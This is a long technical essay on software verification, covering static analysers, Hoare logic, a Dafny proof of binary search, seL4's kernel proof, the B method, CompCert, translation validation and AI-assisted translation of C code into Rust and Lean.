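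At first the team ran Infer overnight and assigned 20 to 30 issues to developers, who fixed almost none of them. The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the issues it reported. The analysis had not changed, and neither had its false-alarm rate, which the team put below 20%. Developers said the overnight reports interrupted other work and often concerned code they no longer worked on.

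Some of Infer's designers had hoped to prove the absence of data races, in which two threads use the same memory at once and at least one of them changes it. Engineers converting the Android app to several threads needed help sooner, so the team built a detector that may miss races. The team proved instead that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of the detector reports only real races. Developers fixed more than 2,500 reported races in the year to March 2018.

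Designers make this choice because a sound analyser must allow for everything it cannot rule out. If a program calls a library whose code is missing, the analyser must assume that the call could change any memory it can reach, so it raises many more alarms. Ignoring unlikely cases removes many of these alarms but also misses some real bugs. Miné and Delmas accept that such bug finders are useful, but not for verification, since code that produces no warnings may still fail.

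Facebook's Infer has moved further in this direction by replacing its original analysis engine with a newer one, Pulse, according to the May 2026 release notes for *Infer version v1.3.0*. Pulse is designed to follow only behaviour that can really occur, and by default it unrolls loops only three times. *Non-Termination Proving* (Vanegue, Villard and colleagues, 2025) extended Pulse to find endless loops and recursion. When run on more than 100 million lines of code, the extended tool found over 30 new bugs but also raised 203 false alarms. The logic behind the tool rules out false alarms, so the implementation evidently falls well short of that logic.

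When such a tool finds nothing, that is very weak evidence that the code is safe. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested Infer, CodeQL and a third tool, Semgrep, on 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 repaired versions of C and C++ code. Newer releases of CodeQL flagged more of the vulnerable versions than older releases did, but their false alarms on repaired versions rose almost in parallel. For all three tools, the number of alarms distinguished vulnerable from repaired versions about as well as a coin toss. The conclusion holds even though the test was somewhat harsh. It counted any alarm in the changed files, even one unrelated to the vulnerability, and used general security queries for CodeQL rather than Microsoft's driver rules.

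### Which method to choose

A sound abstract interpreter is the natural choice for proving the absence of run-time errors when a missed error could kill someone, provided the code avoids recursion and dynamic memory allocation. It can handle programs of several hundred thousand lines. The budget has to cover engineers to investigate every alarm, and probably help from the tool's developers.

Model checking suits properties about the order of events, such as "there are never two leaders", in designs that people can describe with a manageable number of states. For a single intricate routine, bounded model checking is often the easiest method to start with. It needs no invariants, and its counterexamples are real if the machine model is accurate and the formula includes all the relevant code. It can also check more complex properties on small inputs, such as whether binary search gives the right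 answer on every sorted array of up to eight elements.

An unsound tool such as Infer is likely to get more bugs fixed than a sound one when a codebase has tens of millions of lines and changes every day, and developers will stop reading reports if too many are wrong. These tools usually cannot prove on their own that binary search returns −1 only when the key is absent from an array of any length, because the proof needs an invariant about the array's contents that a person generally has to write.

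## Proving programs with annotations and proof assistants

Binary search needs the invariant that every element to the left of `low` is smaller than the key and every element to the right of `high` is larger. Once somebody writes down this short invariant, a tool can do most of the remaining proof using Hoare's method, which works through a program one command at a time.

### A rule for each command

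Most authors now write Hoare's *P*{*Q*}*R* as {*P*} *S* {*R*} and call it a Hoare triple. Here *P* is the precondition, *S* the program and *R* the postcondition.

The rule for assignment works backwards. To find out what must hold before `low = mid + 1`, take the condition wanted afterwards and write `mid + 1` wherever it mentions `low`. If the goal is `low <= n`, this gives:

```
{ mid + 1 <= n }   low = mid + 1   { low <= n }
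```

The assignment rule works backwards because the obvious forward rule, that `x == e` holds after `x = e`, is wrong. For example, after `x = x + 1` it would give `x == x + 1`.

The other rules build larger triples out of smaller ones:

```
sequence:  from  {P} S {Q}  and  {Q} T {R}
           infer {P} S; T {R}

branch:    from  {P and B} S {R}  and  {P and not B} T {R}
           infer {P} if B: S else: T {R}

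loop:      from  {I and B} S {I}
           infer {I} while B: S {I and not B}
```

In the loop rule, *I* is the invariant. If one round of the loop preserves *I*, so does any number of rounds, and when the loop stops, its condition *B* must be false. One may also strengthen a precondition or weaken a postcondition at any point.

A Hoare triple covers only runs that finish, so an endless loop satisfies every triple. To show that a loop ends, the prover needs a measure like Turing's, a whole number that falls with every iteration but cannot go below some limit.

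### Weakest preconditions

In the 1970s Dijkstra turned these rules into a calculation. The weakest precondition wp(*S*, *R*) is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees that *S* finishes with *R* true:

```
wp(x = e, R)             =  R with e in place of x
wp(S; T, R)              =  wp(S, wp(T, R))
wp(if B: S else: T, R)   =  (B ==> wp(S, R)) and (not B ==> wp(T, R))
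```

For example, take `mid = (low + high) / 2` followed by `low = mid + 1`, with the goal `low <= n`. The second command turns the goal into `mid + 1 <= n`, and the first turns that into `(low + high) / 2 + 1 <= n`, a formula about the starting values. To prove {*P*} *S* {*R*}, a tool computes wp(*S*, *R*) and uses a solver to look for values that make *P* true and wp(*S*, *R*) false. If none exist, the triple holds.

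Loops have no such simple formula, because nobody knows in advance how many iterations they will run. Annotation-based verifiers therefore require the programmer to supply the invariant, and use it to split the loop into loop-free pieces.

### Binary search, proved

Here is the routine in Dafny:

```
method Search(a: seq<int>, key: int) returns (r: int)
    requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |a| ==> a[i] <= a[j]
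    ensures r != -1 ==> 0 <= r < |a| && a[r] == key
    ensures r == -1 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] != key
{
    var low, high := 0, |a| - 1;
    while low <= high
        invariant 0 <= low <= |a| && -1 <= high < |a|
        invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < low ==> a[i] < key
        invariant forall i :: high < i < |a| ==> a[i] > key
        decreases high - low + 1
    {
        var mid := (low + high) / 2;
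        if a[mid] == key { return mid; }
        if a[mid] < key { low := mid + 1; } else { high := mid - 1; }
    }
    return -1;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, the three `invariant` lines together form the invariant, and `decreases` gives the measure. The prover must show that the invariant holds when the loop starts, that each iteration preserves it, and that it implies the right result when the loop ends.

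At the start, `low` is 0 and `high` is the last position. No element lies before position 0 or after the last position, so the invariant holds.

Now suppose that it holds at the top of the loop and that `low <= high`. The midpoint is an average rounded down, so it lies between `low` and `high` and is a legal position. If the element there equals the key, the routine returns that position, as the postcondition requires. If the element is smaller than the key, the routine sets `low` to `mid + 1`. Writing `mid + 1` for `low` in the second invariant line gives the formula to prove:

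```
sorted(a)  and  0 <= low <= mid <= high < |a|  and  a[mid] < key
    ==>  forall i :: 0 <= i < mid + 1 ==> a[i] < key
```

If `a[mid]` is smaller than the key, a counterexample would need an element at or before `mid` that is at least as large as the key. That element would be larger than `a[mid]`, which is impossible because the array is sorted. If `a[mid]` is larger than the key, the same argument applies to the elements from `mid` onwards.

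When the loop ends, `low` is greater than `high`. Every position is to the left of `low` or to the right of `high`, so every element is smaller or larger than the key. The key is therefore absent, and returning −1 is correct.

The measure, `high - low + 1`, is the number of elements still under consideration. It is at least 1 whenever the loop runs another round, and each round removes at least the middle element, so the loop must end. Each round leaves at most half the elements, rounded down, so an array of 2,147,483,647 elements has at most one left after 30 looks and none after 31. This proves the time limit in the first section's list of claims.

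The invariant has to be strong enough to prove the routine correct. Suppose the programmer leaves out the line about the elements to the right of `high`. The solver then finds a state with `low` at 0, `high` at −1 and the key at position 0, where the routine is about to wrongly return −1. The real program never reaches this state, but the weakened invariant allows it. Dafny therefore rejects a correct program, and the programmer has to work out that the fault is in the annotation.

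### The obligation that exposes the overflow

The proof so far treats integers as unlimited. With 32-bit integers, every arithmetic operation brings a further obligation, that its result fits. For the midpoint line it is:

```
0 <= low <= high < |a| <= 2147483647   ==>   low + high <= 2147483647
```

This is false. If `low` and `high` are both 1,073,741,824, the last position in an array of 1,073,741,825 elements, their sum is 2,147,483,648, one more than the maximum. Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and SPARK, which verifies programs in a subset of Ada, add the obligation automatically for fixed-size integers. In Dafny, the author has to ask for it, as Dasdan did.

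The repaired line, `low + (high - low) / 2`, creates obligations that the solver can prove. The difference `high - low` is between 0 and `high`, and adding half of it to `low` gives at most `high`. Over unlimited integers the two formulas give the same number, so the rest of the proof does not change.

### Pointers and shared memory

The assignment rule assumes that changing one variable leaves the others unchanged. Pointers break this assumption because two of them can hold the same address. For example, if `[x]`, the memory cell at address `x`, contains 1 and the program runs `[y] = 2`, the rule implies that `[x]` still contains 1, since the condition `[x] == 1` does not mention `[y]`. But if `x` and `y` are the same address, the cell now contains 2.

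One could add the condition that `x` and `y` differ. With 100 pointers, however, that takes 4,950 such conditions, and every routine would have to preserve them. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, builds the condition into its notation. The formula `x ↦ 1` describes a piece of memory consisting of one cell, at address `x`, that contains 1. The formula `P * Q` means that memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying `P` and the other `Q`. The example becomes:

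```
{ x ↦ 1  *  y ↦ 0 }   [y] = 2   { x ↦ 1  *  y ↦ 2 }
```

The star guarantees that the addresses differ. The frame rule extends this to whole routines. If {*P*} *S* {*R*} holds, then {*P* * *F*} *S* {*R* * *F*} also holds, provided *S* does not assign to any variable that appears in *F*. A proof about a routine that sorts one list therefore remains valid in a program with a thousand other lists.

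The same idea works for concurrent threads. If each thread has its own part of memory, one can prove each thread separately and join the results with a star. When several threads share a counter, the proof assigns the counter's memory cell to a lock. Acquiring the lock gives a thread the right to use the cell, and the thread must restore the counter's invariant before releasing the lock.

Annotation-based verifiers often get this separation from the language. Rust's compiler rejects most programs in which two names could be used to change the same memory, so Verus has much less separation to prove. SPARK restricts pointers for the same reason. In Dafny, the programmer instead lists the objects each routine may change.

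### Verifiers and proof assistants compared

In Rocq, Isabelle or Lean, by contrast, a person chooses the proof strategy and the assistant keeps track of what remains to be proved. Suppose someone wants to prove that reversing a list twice gives back the original. They state the theorem and tell the assistant to use induction on the list. The assistant displays two goals, one for the empty list and one for a list with an extra element at the front. The person cannot finish the second goal until they prove a helper theorem about reversing a list with an extra element at the end. Proof assistants can also search for steps automatically, but the kernel still checks the result.

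For binary search this would be a lot of trouble, since a solver can complete the proof once it has the invariant. But the automation is unreliable. *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dafny routine that applies a discount. It divides a percentage between 0 and 100 by 100 and multiplies the result by a price that is at least zero. Dafny could not prove that the answer is at least zero. The solver is not guaranteed to decide formulas that multiply two unknowns, so the programmer had to add a line stating the relevant fact about products.

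A solver can also run out of time without finding either a proof or a counterexample. The programmer then doesn't know whether the program is wrong, the invariant is too weak or the solver searched in the wrong place. Small changes can affect the search, so a proof that took a second may time out after an edit elsewhere or an update to the solver. Mugnier and colleagues, who interviewed 14 Dafny users, describe hardening proofs against such changes as an extra phase of development. Edits also break proofs in a proof assistant, but the assistant usually stops at a particular step and shows the unproved goal.

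Proof assistants also have a smaller trusted base. A Dafny user must trust the code that turns programs into formulas and a large, complicated solver, whereas an Isabelle user must trust mainly its kernel. Proof assistants are also more expressive in practice. Dafny can do induction if the programmer writes the helper theorems as recursive routines, but it is best at proving conditions on one routine at a time. A proof assistant is much better suited to relating every possible run of an operating system to a more abstract description of it.

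An annotation-based verifier is usually the better choice for ordinary routines that have clear preconditions and postconditions and do no I/O. A proof assistant is worth the labour when the theorem concerns a whole system and many other programs will depend on that system.

### seL4: a whole kernel

An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a bug in it can defeat every protection built on top of it. seL4 is a microkernel, so it leaves out everything that can run outside the kernel. File systems, networking and nearly all device drivers run as ordinary programs. The kernel isolates programs from each other, passes messages between them and divides processor time among them. It tracks permissions with capabilities, which are tokens that each give a program certain rights over one object, such as a block of memory.

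On 29 July 2009 a team at the Australian research centre NICTA completed a proof in Isabelle that the C code of the seL4 kernel does only what its specification allows. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) call this property functional correctness in *seL4*. They proved it using three descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the last.

Scheduling shows how these differ. The abstract specification lets the kernel pick any program that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable specification fixes the choice by searching queues in order of priority and taking turns within each. The team wrote this version in Haskell, a language close to mathematics, ran it on a simulator to try out the design, and translated it into Isabelle automatically. The C code, which the team wrote by hand for speed, does the same thing with linked lists and pointers.

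The proof shows that each description refines the one above it, meaning it allows no behaviour that the more abstract one rules out. The team defined when a state of the detailed version matches a state of the abstract one, for instance when a linked list contains the same items as a set. They then proved that whenever two states match and the detailed version takes a step, the abstract version can take a step that makes the states match again. The two versions therefore keep matching however long the kernel runs. The proof allows for ordinary programs doing anything to the memory they can access, so it also covers malicious programs.

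It follows that the kernel never crashes, never dereferences a null pointer and always returns from a request, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. The abstract specification is weak in places, though. For example, its scheduling rule allows a kernel that always chooses the idle thread. The proof that the C code also refines the executable specification rules out such a kernel.

### Invariants took most of the work

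The team proved more than 150 invariants. A simple one is that kernel objects never overlap in memory, and another is that a thread is waiting for a reply if a capability to reply to it exists. Every kernel operation has to preserve all the invariants, even operations that seem unrelated to them, because one stray write through a pointer could damage any structure. In the step from the abstract to the executable specification, invariants took about 80% of the effort.

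Some of this work made the kernel faster. Before seL4 reuses a block of memory, it must check that no references to the old contents remain. A chain of invariants implies that a single pointer comparison is enough, so the kernel doesn't have to search all of memory.

The team also designed the kernel to be easier to verify. It runs with interrupts mostly switched off and checks for them at a few chosen points, which reduces the number of orders in which events can occur. The programmers gave up some features of C, such as `goto` and calls through function pointers. Speed seems not to have suffered much. Passing a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly in another kernel of the same family, although the fast C path used to reach 224 had not yet been verified.

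### What the proof assumes

The 2009 proof covered about 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4. The remaining 1,200 lines start the kernel. The proof assumes that they work, along with 600 lines of assembly code, the C compiler and the hardware. The team later removed the assumption about the compiler on some processors by checking the compiled binary.

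The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the current assumptions. The kernel must manage the processor's caches correctly. Devices that write to memory directly, bypassing the processor's memory protection, must be absent or behave correctly. A later proof that secrets do not leak between programs does not cover leaks through timing. The Foundation considers errors in these assumptions much more likely than an error in Isabelle's checking, and the bugs found since seem to support that.

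### What it cost

The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. Kleppmann calculates that each line of C required 23 lines of proof and half a working day of proof work. About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and the other 11 amount to a little over a quarter of a day per line of C. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second, similar kernel to take only six person-years. All these figures are for people writing proofs by hand, before AI systems could do much of the work.

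The group argued that the proof was cheap compared with conventional security certification, but its figures for the cost of certification differ tenfold, which makes the comparison unreliable. The 2009 paper puts certification at $10,000 per line, or $87 million for seL4, while the statistics page gives $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million.

The effort did find many bugs. Testing and student projects had uncovered 16 in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the proof uncovered another 144. Most were simple slips. For example, the interrupt controller uses the value 255 to signal that no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code compared the result with zero. The earlier stage of the proof had led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of them to fix bugs in the algorithms or the design.

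Changing a verified kernel can take far more work than the size of the change suggests. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and implement, and less than a week to prove. But adding single-use reply capabilities, which affected less than 5% of the code, broke invariants throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

*seL4* (Heiser, 2026) reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If this held exactly, a specification ten times as long would need a hundred times the work. Dividing a system into independent modules helps, but a microkernel's functions depend on each other too much to be separated this way.

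### seL4 in 2026

The proofs have grown to well over a million lines, and seL4 runs in electric cars made by NIO, among other products. Later proofs show that the specification enforces security properties, for example that a program cannot change another's data without permission. These results also hold for the C code because of the refinement proof.

Coverage depends on the processor and build settings. The seL4 Foundation's 2024 presentation *sel4 verification* counted 18 of 32 configurations as verified. The foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists functional correctness for Arm, RISC-V and Intel's x86 processors, but security proofs only for some Arm and RISC-V configurations. In 2026 the company Proofcraft completed the proof of confidentiality on 64-bit Arm, according to the foundation's *seL4 News*. Proofcraft also proved functional correctness on RISC-V for a version that limits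 how much processor time each program can use, a feature that cars and other real-time systems need. All these proofs assume a single processor core. The foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the multicore proofs for completion in the third quarter of 2028.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in seL4's verified code since 2009. For comparison, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that one AI-driven search in 2026 found 948 flaws in Linux that let a user gain extra privileges, though Linux is much larger and does far more.

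Bugs still appear in the parts that the proofs assume to be correct. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a critical one that affected even verified configurations on 32-bit Arm. A program with enough permissions could crash the kernel by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. The theorem was still valid, but it assumed that cache maintenance could not disturb the kernel. The next release fixed further problems outside the proofs' scope, some of which Anthropic had reported.

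Version 16.0.0 also came with a warning about overflow. The release made memory available up to the end of the 32-bit address range, which could break allocation libraries that run outside the kernel. Such a library might check that an address lies below the end of a block with `addr < base + size`. For a 4,096-byte block at the top of the range, `base + size` is 2^32, which wraps around to 0, so the test fails for every address in the block. The seL4 Foundation told developers to compare with the block's last address instead, using `addr <= base + (size - 1)`.

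## Program transformation, from specification to machine code

The seL4 team wrote the kernel's C code by hand and then spent years proving that it matched the specification. Another approach is to start from a description that is easy to trust and transform it into an efficient program in small steps that each preserve correctness. Every program in a language like C also goes through at least one such transformation when a compiler turns its source code into the machine code that the processor runs.

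### Folding and unfolding

In *A transformation system for developing recursive programs*, Burstall and Darlington (1977) proposed writing a simple program first and then making it efficient with a few fixed rules. Their programs are sets of equations. The program below, adapted from Pettorossi and Proietti's *Rules and Strategies for Program Transformation*, adds up the even numbers in a list. The notation `x:xs` means a list whose first element is `x` and whose remaining elements are the list `xs`.

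```
evens([])    = []
evens(x:xs)  = if odd(x) then evens(xs) else x : evens(xs)
sum([])      = 0
sum(x:xs)    = x + sum(xs)
evensum(xs)  = sum(evens(xs))
```

The last equation is plainly right, but it wastes memory. For [3, 4, 5, 6] it builds the list [4, 6] only to add it up and throw it away. Two rules can remove the extra list. Unfolding replaces a call to a function with the function's definition, and folding replaces an expression that matches a definition with a call. Applied to a list `x:xs`, they give:

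```
evensum(x:xs)
  = sum(evens(x:xs))                                        unfold evensum
  = sum(if odd(x) then evens(xs) else x : evens(xs))        unfold evens
  = if odd(x) then sum(evens(xs)) else sum(x : evens(xs))   move sum inside
  = if odd(x) then sum(evens(xs)) else x + sum(evens(xs))   unfold sum
  = if odd(x) then evensum(xs) else x + evensum(xs)         fold evensum
```

For the empty list, unfolding gives `evensum([]) = 0`. The new function goes through the list once and builds no intermediate list. Each line of the derivation equals the one before it, so the derivation is also the proof, and nobody has to find a loop invariant. Pettorossi and Proietti consider this an advantage of the method, because the invariants of very efficient algorithms are often intricate.

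The derivation does not prove that the new function stops. Folding the original equation without unfolding anything first gives `evensum(xs) = evensum(xs)`, which is true but runs forever. The rules guarantee only that the new program gives the right answer if it stops, so termination needs a separate check. The derived version does stop, because each recursive call receives a shorter list.

The rules don't tell the programmer which steps to take either. Some derivations need a new helper function, which early researchers called a "eureka" function because somebody had to think of it. Other programs can't be derived at all. *How powerful are folding/unfolding transformations* proves that the rules can reduce the depth of a program's recursion by at most a constant factor. Linear search through a sorted list of a billion numbers can take a billion comparisons, while binary search takes about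 thirty, and the ratio grows with the length of the list. No sequence of folds and unfolds can therefore turn linear search into binary search, so someone has to supply the idea of halving the list.

### Refinement and the B method

Folding and unfolding keep the program's result the same. In refinement, developers can also make choices that the old description left open. The B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial developed in the 1980s and 1990s, is a way to build whole programs by refinement. Developers begin with an abstract description and replace it in stages with more concrete ones. At each stage a tool generates proof obligations, the statements that must be true for the new stage to refine the previous one.

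For example, suppose a railway depot has 20 sidings and a program assigns one to each arriving train. The abstract description might be:

```
occupied: a set of siding numbers, empty at the start
assign:   requires that some siding is not in occupied
          choose any s not in occupied
          add s to occupied
```

A computer has no built-in sets, so the next stage uses an array:

```
taken:    an array of 20 true-or-false values, all false at the start
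assign:   s = 1
          while taken[s]: s = s + 1
          taken[s] = true
link:     for every t, taken[t] is true exactly when t is in occupied
```

The `link` line relates the two descriptions. It holds at the start, when the set is empty and every value is false. The developers must then prove that if the link holds and the array version assigns a siding, the abstract version could have assigned the same one, and the link still holds afterwards. They must also prove that the loop stops inside the array, which follows from the requirement that some siding is free. The array version always takes the lowest-numbered free siding, which is allowed because the abstract version permits any free siding.

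The seL4 proof used the same relation, but the B method checks it during development. When the description contains only constructs that a computer can execute, a translator turns it into code in a language such as Ada. The proofs do not cover that translation.

Matra Transport used the B method for the safety-critical software of Line 14 of the Paris Métro, a driverless line that opened in October 1998. *Formal Methods: Theory Becoming Practice* (Abrial, 2007) reports 115,000 lines of B, 86,000 lines of Ada and 27,800 proof obligations for the project. An automatic prover handled all but 8.1% of the obligations, and people proved the remaining 2,250 or so in 7.1 person-months. The later shuttle at Roissy airport had more software, at 158,000 lines of Ada, but people had to prove only 3.3% of its obligations, which took 4.6 person-months.

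These figures count only the interactive proving, not the work of writing the B descriptions. Even so, the difference from seL4's 20 person-years is large, probably in large part because developers wrote the train software in a form that suits the prover, whereas seL4's code is full of pointers into shared data structures.

Lecomte, Servat and Pouzancre (2007) report in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* that nobody found a bug in the Line 14 software after the proofs, either in testing or in operation. The software was still at version 1.0 in 2007. All three worked for ClearSy, which maintains the main B tool, but nine years without a correction would be hard to explain if the software had many faults.

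### What a verified compiler guarantees

A proof about Ada or C code says nothing about the binary if the compiler makes a mistake. CompCert, a C compiler whose development Xavier Leroy led, comes with a Rocq proof that rules out most such mistakes. For every source program *S* and every compiled program *C*, the theorem states:

```
if    compile(S) succeeds and returns C
and   S never does anything undefined
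then  behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(S)
```

A behaviour is what an outside observer could see of a program, which is its inputs and outputs in order and whether it stops. The compiled program *C* may have fewer behaviours than the source program *S*, because the C language leaves some choices to the compiler, such as which function to run first in `f() + g()`. Compilation is therefore another refinement, and any property that concerns only observable behaviour carries over from *S* to *C*.

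*Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes a compiler with 14 passes, each of which makes one change to the program, such as removing repeated calculations or assigning variables to processor registers. The proof treats each pass separately and then chains the results. It took about three person-years. In Leroy's tests, the compiled programs ran about 12% slower on average than the same programs compiled with GCC, a widely used compiler, at its second optimisation level.

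A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy CompCert's theorem, so experiments must show whether CompCert is useful. The theorem's definition of behaviour excludes running time and memory use, so it does not rule out leaks through timing. The proof also ends at assembly language, the readable form of machine code, and does not cover the ordinary assembler and linker that then produce the binary.

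The condition about undefined operations matters most in practice. CompCert's description of C makes 32-bit addition wrap around, so the overflow in binary search's `(low + high) / 2` is defined. But the overflow leads to a read outside the array, which is undefined. The theorem does not cover what the program does after that, so a verified compiler does not fix this kind of bug.

### Testing the compilers

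The comparison of CompCert with ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) shows how much difference the proof makes. The team used Csmith, a generator of random C programs. Csmith avoids every operation that the C standard leaves undefined, and it ensures that choices the standard leaves to the compiler can't affect the output. Each program therefore has only one correct output, a checksum of its variables printed at the end. The team compiled each program with several compilers and optimisation settings and ran the binaries. If most binaries printed the same checksum and one printed a different one, that one had almost certainly been miscompiled.

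"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs found over three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other main open-source compiler. GCC's developers classed 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to block a release. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert also had bugs at first. It evaluated the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, although it is always true because the right-hand side is 0 or 1. CompCert had treated the comparison as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in the part that reads the source text, the front end, which the proof did not yet cover. Two more bugs involved programs that needed a lot of stack memory. CompCert put the number −44,432 in an instruction that has only 16 bits for it and cannot hold anything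 below −32,768. The machine model had not included that limit, but the assembler rejected the instruction.

Csmith found no wrong-code bug in the verified passes, although it found many in the corresponding parts of the other compilers. Leroy then extended the proof to cover the conversions that had been faulty, and about six years of processor time spent testing the new version revealed no wrong code. The same method had found wrong code in every other compiler tested, so this is strong evidence that the proof accounts for the difference.

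### Checking each compilation

Most developers want the speed and features of GCC or LLVM, which are far too large to verify as they stand. Translation validation checks the output of an unmodified compiler each time it runs. The compiler can then be arbitrarily complicated, provided the checker is correct. The same applies to the compilers that prepare neural networks for graphics processors. However, the checker may fail to confirm a correct translation, and the developer then has to find out why.

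Alive2 compares an LLVM function before and after an optimisation, using a solver to search for an input on which the new version does something the old one does not allow. Suppose LLVM replaces `x + 1 > x` with `true`. If overflow wraps around, the solver returns *x* = 2,147,483,647, for which *x* + 1 is negative and the comparison is false. If overflow is undefined, as it is for signed integers in C, the original allows any result for that input, so Alive2 accepts the change.

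Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite and found 47 new bugs. The work also led to eight corrections to the manual that defines LLVM's internal language, because the compiler's developers had not always agreed on what an instruction meant. Like a bounded model checker, Alive2 can miss errors in later rounds of a loop. It also does not check the step in which LLVM generates machine code.

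In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell, Myreen and Klein extended the verification of the seL4 kernel to its binary. They translated the machine code into logical formulas using a mathematical description of the Arm processor, and did the same for the C code using the description of C from the existing seL4 proof. Solvers then showed, function by function, that the machine code refined the C. This covered all the C functions in the earlier proof, from a kernel of about 9,500 lines. The method worked on the output of an unmodified GCC at its first optimisation level, and on most of the kernel at the second.

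CompCert would have been an alternative, but its theorem uses its own description of C, and nobody had proved that this description agreed with the one in the seL4 proof. The binary check shows that the binary refines the C code. Since the C code refines the abstract specification, the binary does too. This result no longer depends on the compiler and linker being correct, but it does depend on the solvers and the description of the Arm processor being correct.

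### Proving the binary itself

Without a proof about the source code, a compiler has no proven property to preserve. One can instead prove the wanted property of the binary directly. Anthropic did this for its 123 libraries, and *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) did it for the library behind the messaging app Signal.

This takes the compiler and the description of the programming language out of the trusted base. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that it also avoids the need to describe many languages, since C, Rust and other languages all compile to the same kind of machine code. Hand-written assembly, which proofs about C usually have to skip, needs no special treatment.

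A proof about machine code needs an accurate description of the processor's instructions and of how the operating system treats a running program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof that follows a small Linux program from start to exit. The proof assumes that the program runs on one particular processor, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. It shows that every run that reaches the programmer's own code ends in a specified way, but it does not rule out a crash during start-up.

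The binary also contains much more than the programmer wrote. Before Leip's program reaches its own first line, glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, compares some strings. Its comparison routine for the chosen processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the equivalent in a simpler library, compiled for the simpler RISC-V processor, has 14 and 4. Machine code also has no arrays or records, only bytes and registers, which makes it harder even to state a property. Each recompilation can change the code that the proof is about.

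Keles concludes that the trusted base is still huge. That seems right for a single program, but the same processor description can be used for every binary that runs on that processor, so the effort of testing it is shared among many programs. When a project already has a proof about its source code, as seL4 did, translation validation looks like the better choice, because people can keep reasoning about arrays and lists. Proving the binary makes more sense for old libraries, especially when AI systems do the tedious part.

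### From C to Rust

Many owners of old C code would rather replace it. Rust's compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory, so translating C into Rust can remove a whole class of vulnerabilities without anyone writing a specification. In 2024 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a programme that aims to automate the translation by combining program analysis with AI models. The resulting code is meant to be as good as a skilled Rust programmer's.

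An older tool, C2Rust, translates C into Rust by fixed rules, but most of its output is "unsafe" Rust, in which the programmer rather than the compiler is responsible for memory safety. The result behaves like the original and keeps its memory errors. AI models write more natural Rust, but they can change what the program does, and developers mostly rely on tests to catch such changes. *CRUST-Bench* (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 100 C projects and gave each a set of Rust tests. OpenAI's o1 passed the tests for only 15 projects on its first attempt. That figure is out of date, since o1 dates from 2024 and newer models are much better at programming.

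In early 2026, Andreas Kling, who leads the Ladybird web browser, used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to move part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* describes the work, which took about two weeks and produced some 25,000 lines. Kling required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte, and ran both on the project's tests. This is good evidence that the two versions are equivalent on the tested programs, and about as much as one can get without a proof.

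A sensible theorem about translating C into safe Rust would require the same behaviour only where the C program does nothing undefined, which is the condition in CompCert's theorem. Exact equivalence on every input would require the translation to reproduce faults such as reading outside an array. For example, if the midpoint calculation in a binary search overflows, a direct translation into safe Rust that still uses 32-bit integers either stops at the overflow or computes a negative midpoint and stops when it tries to use it as an index. The translation can't read data outside the array, but it still doesn't find the item.

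Translation by fixed rules has also improved. *Compiling C to Safe Rust, Formalized* (Fromherz and Protzenko, 2024) defines rules for translating a restricted form of C into safe Rust. Fromherz and Protzenko used them to produce an 80,000-line Rust version of the verified cryptographic library HACL\*. Applying the library's existing proofs to the Rust code requires trusting the translator.

According to *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), Microsoft engineers are verifying a Rust rewrite of the company's cryptographic library, SymCrypt, without having to prove it equivalent to the old program. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, where the engineers prove its properties. Where a good specification exists, as it does for cryptographic algorithms, proving that the new code meets it is better than matching the old code, because a faithful translation would copy the old code's bugs.

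### lean-zip: letting an agent rewrite the code

An AI model used a similar approach on zlib, a C library that compresses data. It rewrote the library in Lean as lean-zip, ran the new version through zlib's test suite and proved the round-trip theorem for every compression level and all data under one gigabyte. De Moura calls the code proved correct, but the theorem covers only the Lean version, and only the tests compare that version with the C library.

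The proof made changing the code much safer. Lorica reports that AI agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip to make it faster, and Lean checked the proof after each change. If a change broke the proof, the agents had to repair the proof or drop the change, so nobody needed to read every new version. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust library took 5.77 seconds. Some other libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

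The agents have this freedom only in what the theorem covers. They could invent a new file format without violating the theorem, as long as they changed the compressor and the decompressor together. Other proofs and tests have to rule this out.

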